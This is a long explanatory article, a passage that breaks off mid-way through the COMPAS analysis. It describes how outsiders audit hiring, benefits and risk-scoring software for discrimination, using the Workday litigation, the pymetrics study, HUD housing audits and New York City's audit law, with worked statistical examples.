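# Testing AI systems for discrimination from outside: what inputs and outputs can show

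## What it means to test a system for discrimination from outside

Employers, lenders, advertising platforms and public agencies use software to help decide who gets an interview or a loan and who is investigated more closely. Testing such a system for discrimination from outside means comparing its inputs and outputs to find out whether it treats groups of people differently, without seeing its code or training data. Researchers usually call this an algorithm audit. Journalists, academics, regulators and people suing over a decision all run these audits. Most of the methods come from social scientists who had spent decades measuring discrimination by landlords and employers, whose reasoning they also couldn't inspect directly.

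Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree from Morehouse College, and he suffers from anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday in February 2023, and Judge Rita Lin set out his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), in the U.S. District Court, N.D. California. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Lauren Weber (2025), describes how he received rejections in the middle of the night or heard nothing, and noticed that many of the employers shared a software supplier. As outsiders, Mobley and Weber could not look inside the screening model. They had only one person's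 applications and the outcomes.

That is weak evidence. A rejection within the hour at one in the morning suggests that no human read the application, but a simple rule that turns away anyone without a particular licence would produce the same timing. Rejection is also the normal outcome. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, counted more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers through the software in 2024, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had average odds each time and the applications were independent, the chance of getting no offers from 100 applications would be about 1 in 2,700. But the applications were not independent, because much the same history went to every employer, and anything in it that put off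 one could put off the next. Mobley also could not apply again as a white man of 30 to see what changed.

Suing Workday gave Mobley less access to its internal information than one might expect. He asked for the data on group membership that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, accepted the answer in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A year later, Beeler denied two further requests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data because its attorneys had curated the data to give legal advice, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant records. Beeler did order Workday to hand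 over its own documents prepared for federal employment regulators, since Workday uses the tools it sells.

Workday points to those gaps in its latest filings, from November 2026, which oppose letting the applicants sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two sets of employers is sensible, but with only one offer for every 13 applications, most people will report rejection or silence from both whether or not the feature discriminates. The court has not ruled on whether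 the software discriminates, and the hearing on the group claims is set for March 9, 2027.

### What an outsider can see

How much an auditor can learn depends first on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its internal activity as it handles an input, and can train it further to see what changes. Grey-box access covers the range between these, for instance when a developer reveals the probabilities behind an answer but keeps the rest closed.

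Casper and colleagues also coined the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how people built and deployed the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor could have all of this and still have no way to query the system. Most of what Mobley's lawyers asked Beeler for was information of this kind. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access alone is too little for a rigorous audit, a disputed claim that bears on what inside access adds.

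Mobley had less than black-box access, since he could not send the screening model inputs of his choice and read its scores. He could only look back at decisions already made. Passive observation can still be powerful when the records cover thousands of people, and a court or a public-records law sometimes makes such records available. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) uses the standard statistical distinction between an observational study, in which the researcher measures outcomes and manipulates nothing, and an experiment, in which the researcher changes the variable of interest and observes what follows.

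The difference between studying past decisions and submitting test inputs matters most for claims about cause. Suppose a researcher has records of 10,000 hiring decisions and finds that Black applicants advanced less often than white ones. The two groups may also have differed in experience, in the jobs they applied for, or in the month they applied, and the records may not cover all of that. A researcher who writes the applications can keep everything else fixed. This shows how the system responds to a chosen change, but because the applicants are invented, researchers still need the records to learn how often real applications differ in that way and how many people lost a job because of it.

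### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. A system can discriminate on a protected attribute without having a field for it, by using a proxy, which is an input that carries information about the attribute. An ordinary résumé contains many proxies. Morehouse is an all-male, historically Black college, so its name on a résumé points to both race and sex. Mobley's graduation year, 1995, gives a good idea of his age. The judge in his lawsuit also let a disability claim go ahead that treats gaps in employment as a proxy, which the employers' association ASE pointed out to its members. Mobley also alleges that the personality tests some employers required were likely to reveal mental health disorders.

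All this shows that the information was available for a model to use. In Mobley's case, nobody outside Workday has shown whether the model did use it. Experiments that send out résumés identical except for the name are designed to answer that sort of question.

US law recognises two broad kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, for example by marking down a résumé because the applicant is Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, regardless of intent. For example, a rule against employment gaps does not mention disability, but it may exclude many people who took time off for illness. European law makes a closely similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

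An auditor tests for disparate treatment by changing the attribute, or a signal of it, and checking whether the output changes. Testing for disparate impact requires outcome rates for real groups of people who went through the real process. US courts also generally tie disparate treatment to intent. In July 2024, Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed on race, age and disability, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. An applicant outside the company would struggle to allege that intent in detail.

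A statistical gap does not win a disparate impact case by itself. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, explains that once the plaintiff has shown that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would have met the employer's needs but that the employer refused to adopt. Outside testing mostly bears on the first step, because business necessity depends on what the job requires, and an auditor who has only inputs and outputs can usually say little about that.

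### The measures

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and nearly everything else in this field builds on it. If a system passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, the selection rates a and b are 0.60 and 0.42, the numbers of applicants m and n are both 100, and the selection rate p for everyone together is 102 out of 200, or 0.51. The table gives the formulas, with the same calculation for a smaller sample alongside.

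| Measure | Formula | 60 of 100 against 42 of 100 | 12 of 20 against 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | selected ÷ applicants | 0.60 and 0.42 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Difference in selection rates | a − b | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Impact ratio | b ÷ a | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| z | (a − b) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)] | about 2.5 | about 1.3 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under a rule of thumb in US federal agencies' 1978 guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B, with a ratio of 0.70, fails the rule. The rule flags cases worth a closer look, and failing it does not prove a violation.

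Chance also produces gaps, so even a lottery that treated both groups alike would rarely pass exactly the same number from each. The two-sample z-test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would tend to produce. Its denominator is the typical size of those chance gaps, about 0.071 for groups of 100. Dividing the observed gap of 0.18 by 0.071 gives a z of about 2.5. Researchers conventionally call a z beyond 1.96 in either direction statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that extreme only one time in 20. It would produce a z at least as far from zero as 2.5 about one time in 90.

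The smaller sample has a wider gap and a lower impact ratio, so it looks worse under the four-fifths rule, but the evidence of discrimination is much weaker. With 20 people in each group, the typical gap due to chance is 0.158, z is only about 1.3, and a fair process would produce a difference this large about one time in five. That formula is an approximation that works poorly on small numbers; Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a probability nearer one in three. Chance could therefore explain the gap, but this doesn't show that the process is fair, since a sample of 20 per group would miss a good deal of real discrimination. With 50 people in each group and the same rates of 60% and 40%, z reaches 2.0.

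With large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a system selects 5,000 of 10,000 people from one group and 4,800 of 10,000 from another, the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but z is about 2.8. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is small. Whether two percentage points matter is a judgement about the decision at stake. The impact ratio can also make a small gap look large when favourable decisions are rare. Selection rates of 3% and 2% give a ratio of 0.67, although they differ by only one percentage point. If an auditor reports the ratio without the underlying counts, readers can't judge either problem.

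The test also assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. This is true when a system scores each applicant alone against a fixed pass mark, but not when applicants compete for five places. Nor is it true when an auditor sends the same résumé twice under different names, because the two results are related and require a test designed for pairs.

Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. Where the true answer is known, auditors can compare errors instead, and two rates are standard:

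False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

False negative rate = false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives)

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to look for fraud among 200 claimants, of whom 150 are honest and 50 are not. The software flags 15 of the honest claimants, so the false positive rate is 15 ÷ 150, or 10%. It misses 10 of the dishonest ones, so the false negative rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. An auditor would work out both rates for each group and could apply the same z-test to the difference, but the samples would be smaller because only honest claimants count towards the false positive rate and only dishonest ones towards the false negative rate. The auditor would also need to know the correct answer for each person, which is harder to get. In Mobley's case, there is no record of who would have done the job well.

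### From housing audits to algorithm audits

Sending in one's own test cases is a much older practice than machine learning. In the spring of 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had about 300 white and 300 Black auditors shop for homes in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Housing Discrimination Study* (1991) calls this the first national audit study of housing discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) describes the procedure. The organisers drew agencies at random from newspaper advertisements and matched each white auditor with a Black auditor of the same sex and of similar age, appearance, income and family size. The two visited the same agency one after the other and asked for identical housing. After a rental visit, each auditor drove out of the agent's sight and filled in a 37-question form.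 The pair could not compare notes until the audits in their area were over.

There were 3,264 of these audits. Wienk and colleagues put discrimination in housing availability, the main index, at 27% in the rental market and 15% in sales. They calculated that if 27% of rental agents discriminate, a Black person who visits four of them has a 72% chance of meeting discrimination at least once (1 − 0.73⁴ ≈ 0.72).

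Two visitors can get different answers for innocent reasons, for instance because someone else took an apartment between their visits. On the number of apartments that agents volunteered, 40% of audits showed no difference, 42% favoured the white auditor and 18% favoured the Black auditor. Chance differences should favour each side about equally often, so the important figure is the net difference of 24 points. Wienk and colleagues tested whether differences like this could be due to chance. They had enough audits to do so for the country, but not for each city. In one area they estimated discrimination at 30%, but the true level could have been anywhere from 3% to 57%.

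HUD has repeated the exercise about once a decade, and the fourth round covered 28 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial And Ethnic Minorities 2012*. Accounts differ on when the method began. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit government economists at HUD in the 1970s. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers ran studies together to document discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. The method seems to have begun in that earlier period and reached national scale in the 1970s. HUD relied on local organisations and on people with long experience of fair housing tests.

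Sandvig and colleagues adapted the method to software. They noted that HUD wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of Google. That makes it closer to an investigation than to a survey, and the company may well resist. They described five designs for these audits.

In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and reads it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers as well as researchers. Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that reading the code would reveal much. They argued that researchers should not expect to find a line that checks for race and then discriminates, and that harmful behaviour may appear only when the program runs on a particular set of data. They noted that even expert programmers had argued in public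 over what a published piece of Reddit's ranking code does.

A user survey, also called a noninvasive user audit, collects what ordinary users searched for and saw, without interfering with the platform. Because it only observes, it is hard to tell what caused any differences in what users saw. The survey also needs enough users from every group of interest, and it depends on their memory and honesty unless software records the results automatically. People are least willing to share what they do online about health and money, where discrimination can harm them most.

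In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and stores the replies. A journalist at The Atlantic used one to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. Scraping works well for public information, but the requests do not resemble a real user's behaviour. Sandvig and colleagues also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

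A sock puppet audit most resembles the housing studies. Programs pose as users who differ only in the trait being tested, so the researcher controls the comparison and can study topics that real people would not discuss, such as HIV status. It requires deceiving the platform and feeding it false data. A crowdsourced audit uses paid or volunteer people instead of programs. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, largely because hiring people to act like programs seemed legally safer than using programs that pose as people, a distinction they found absurd.

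The traditional audit studies on which these designs are modeled are deliberately simple, because their evidence often ends up in a lawsuit. They assign testers by coin toss and may report results as plain percentages. Sandvig and colleagues described them as "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them". This makes the results easier both to follow and to challenge on their merits. A judge can quickly understand a difference between 42% and 18%, and the landlords' lawyers can ask how well the testers were matched.

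Later researchers adapted the five designs. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, 21 of them about discrimination, and sorted them by Sandvig and colleagues' methods, leaving out the user survey and adding the "carrier puppet", a false account whose activity can affect real users. Bandy found code audits under-explored, even though a growing number of influential algorithms had become open source.

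## Comparing recorded decisions across groups

An auditor who has a file of a system's past decisions can look for discrimination without querying the system. Ideally, the file has one row per application, with the date, the job and an identifier that shows when the same person appears twice. Each person also needs a group label, such as the race or sex they gave on a form. The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate and the impact ratio, and uses a z-test or something similar to check whether chance could have produced the difference in rates.

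The arithmetic takes minutes, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the data. The gap between groups can differ between a screening program's recommendations, the interviews and the job offers. A file that holds only the offers mixes the software's choices with those that managers made later. The auditor must also decide which applications to compare with each other and how to handle applicants with no group label.

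### One vendor, 4.2 million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) faced all of these choices on a large scale in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. No earlier study had followed one vendor's live decisions across many employers.

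The games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, with random profiles from its database for contrast. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". About 42% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and no employer could read them all. The researchers did not know what each employer did with the recommendations, so their figures describe the software's output, not whom the employers hired.

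There were reasons to expect little sign of discrimination. The games don't ask about race, pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had published an analysis that found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled all the applications. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

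But an average across jobs can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
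|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (white applicants lower) |
| Finance | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 (Black applicants lower) |
| Both pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule, with a z-score of about 2.9, but the pooled figures show no gap. A Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit from Black applicants being favored for the warehouse job.

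Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose a system recommends 30% of both Black and white applicants for one job and 70% of both for another. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job and 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the second, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 38% for Black applicants and 62% for white applicants. US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that an auditor of a vendor should do the same.

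### Testing hundreds of positions at once

They repeated the comparison for every position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. A position counted as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

When so many positions are tested, some will show a disparity by chance. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96, in one direction or the other, one time in 20. So even if race had made no difference in any of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, about 39 would still have shown such a result, roughly half of them against Black applicants.

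The researchers dealt with this by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor ranks the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With n positions, the limit for the first is 0.05 ÷ n, for the second 2 × 0.05 ÷ n, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The auditor finds the position furthest down the list whose p-value is within its limit, and flags it and every position above it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms.

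With five positions, for instance, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the correction flags the first three. The fourth would have counted as significant if tested alone, but 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04.

| Group | Selection rate, pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
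|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Of the positions that the researchers could test, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The correction matters most for Hispanic applicants, where it removes nearly all the apparent cases. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected counts may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can pick out the employers whose positions look worst. Seventeen positions had an adverse impact on women, and one had an adverse impact on men.

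The affected positions were popular. They received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If every group had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes these as applications from "qualified" candidates, but the researchers had no measure of who was qualified.

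Even sorting the positions by occupation hid nearly all of this. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures rest on eight and ten positions, respectively.

### Rejections that fall on the same people

Because each person had an identifier, Bommasani and colleagues could also check whether the same people were rejected repeatedly, a question relevant to Mobley's 100 or more rejections. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. That is a small number of people, but the researchers found more repeated rejection than chance would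 produce at every number of applications.

For comparison, the study used an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The two sets of jobs differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that sharing a vendor causes repeated rejection, but there is an obvious mechanism. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could hurt a person's applications to several employers. In 42 cases, different companies were using the same model.

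After observing existing decisions, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Real applicants can't apply for everything, so the researchers also limited people to models that had assessed applicants to the same jobs. A person then needed about 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

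### When the records do not give a person's race

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics file have no recorded race. Some declined to answer. Others never saw the question, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask it. As a result, fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that their totals are too low, since they could not count affected people who gave no race or affected positions with too little data. They are probably right about the totals, but the measured gap within a position could be too large or too small if people who state their race differ from people who don't. Suppose 100 Black applicants state their race and the software recommends 50 of them, while another 100 Black applicants leave the question blank and the software recommends 40. The auditor would calculate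 a recommendation rate of 50% for Black applicants, when the true rate is 45%.

Auditors often fill the gap by inferring race from a person's surname and address. The usual method in the United States is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It begins with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, and then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of that product over all races

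For example, a person might have a surname whose bearers are half Black and half white, and live in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is only roughly true, since recent immigrants with the same surnames, for instance, often settle near each other.

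The auditor can then put each person in their most likely group. Mistakes here mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured gap. Suppose every applicant is either Black or white, and half have an 80% probability of being Black while the other half have a 20% probability. The software recommends 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. Among the people the auditor labels Black, the rate is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. Among those labelled white, it is 57%. The measured ratio is therefore 0.84, so a system that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

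Some auditors instead count each person fractionally, for example as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. That avoids assigning anyone to a single group, but it does worse in this example, giving rates of 49.8% and 55.2% and a ratio of 0.90.

Errors can also make the gap look too big. The method is most likely to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas, whose outcomes may differ from those of other Black people. Suppose that 70 of 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and the software recommends 40% of them. The other 30 live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and the software recommends 60% of them, the same as for white applicants. The true rate for Black applicants is 46%. If the auditor labels those 30 people white, the measured rate drops to 40% and its ratio to the white rate falls from 0.77 to 0.67.

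An auditor who knows the true race of some applicants can test the inference on them and see which way it errs. Bommasani and colleagues had true labels for 40% of applicants but no names, so they could not infer the rest. The method is also of little use for other protected attributes, because a surname and address are only weak evidence of someone's age and almost no evidence of a disability.

### How outsiders get the records

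pymetrics handed over its records voluntarily. The agreement, which Bommasani and colleagues printed with their paper, let the company review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential business information, but gave it no veto over the findings. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start to fix the problem and have its efforts described in the publication. Either side could end the arrangement at 30 days' notice, and the university had to delete the data when it expired. These are good terms for a researcher, and they may be hard to get again. The researchers know of no workable way to obtain such data from other vendors, and they worry that their own results will discourage companies from sharing.

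Outsiders can use freedom-of-information laws to request data from public agencies. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated a model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to flag suspicious claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency refused to release details of the model, arguing that they would help people cheat. The reporters instead got data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency, which had once studied the model. The data covered about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, about 1,000 picked at random and the rest by the model. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

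The thousand random cases made this possible. If 70% of flagged people are women, we still need to know what share of claimants are women to tell whether the model flags them disproportionately. A random sample of claimants provides an estimate of that share. The agency had also investigated the people in the sample, so the reporters could see whom the model had wrongly flagged.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records, but Mobley's case shows how a vendor's contracts can obstruct disclosure. Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, largely because a contract clause states that the customer owns that data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but Maatman and colleagues report that some of the organisations subpoenaed told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged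 the parties to resolve the matter between themselves. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, though not the privileged tests.

Mobley argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, not that it was his prospective employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025 Lin let him and four other plaintiffs over 40 invite other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And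 Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds but left those of Black applicants, women and people over 40 in place (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of all affected applicants. Workday replied in November that the case lumps together three features, which two companies built on different data and which each customer switches on and configures for itself. Workday also argued, Bot Mutiny reports, that for most of the 15,000 people in the age claim there is no evidence that any of these features scored them. These points have some statistical merit, since the pymetrics study shows how misleading a pooled figure can be. But settling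 them would require records of which applicants each feature scored and how, and the plaintiffs have struggled to get most of those records. If Workday succeeds, Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the age claim would break up into individual suits. Each applicant would then have to seek the same data alone.

### New York City's disclosure law

A government can also require the comparison and make employers publish it. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

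The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, a group's rate is the share of its members who score above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although someone suing under another law might be able to use the result. The city's guidance does not let auditors infer missing labels. The audit does not cover age or disability. This may be why the data that Workday produced contains no ages, though the available accounts of the case don't confirm it.

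The law also allows a vendor to combine data from several employers into one audit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to combine all data across positions and employers. A pooled audit of pymetrics would have shown a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, but not the 82 positions with an adverse impact.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion and lets each employer judge whether its tool does. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell that employer apart from one that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring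 the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Its staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but a system that relies on complaints works only if applicants know that a tool assessed them, and an employer that posts no notice keeps them from finding out.

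### US disparate-impact law since 2025

Comparisons of recorded decisions matter in US courts mainly because of the theory of disparate impact. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directs the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with a disparate impact in programmes it funds.

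Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. But they have lost the support of the EEOC, which can subpoena employers' records. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing its own guidance on software and adverse impact, which it later deleted.

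The law on age is less settled because a separate statute covers age discrimination. Two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, have held that this statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reports that Workday relied on those decisions in January 2026. Lin allowed the age claims anyway. In July the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

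By contrast, California's regulators have clarified that the state's existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS. A Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, Mills reports.

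## Why a difference in outcomes may not settle the question

A gap in selection rates, even one as well measured as those in the pymetrics records, shows what a system did but not why. With four million applications, an auditor can almost rule out chance, but the records may still lack the fact that explains the gap. People can also agree on every number and still disagree about whether the system is fair, as they did over a piece of court software in 2016.

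### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, is a program that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested these scores for racial bias. Its journalists used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept only the pretrial scores, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

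| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

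Northpointe's reply relied on the last row. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend, so the score indicated a similar risk regardless of group. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value, or PPV, and equal PPVs predictive parity.

Both sides had their sums right. They started from the same 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged, but ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 who did not reoffend, and Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 who had a higher-risk score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties the two sides' figures together:

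FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. With a false negative rate of 0.35, the software flags 65% of them, or 325. With a PPV of 0.6, those 325 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the software also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore about 0.43.

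A second group of 1,000 people has the same PPV and false negative rate but a base rate of 0.4. The software flags 260 of the 400 who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 0.29. It differs from the first group's rate even though nobody set a different standard for the two groups. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.43 while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the software would have to flag 97.5% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 65% in the first group.

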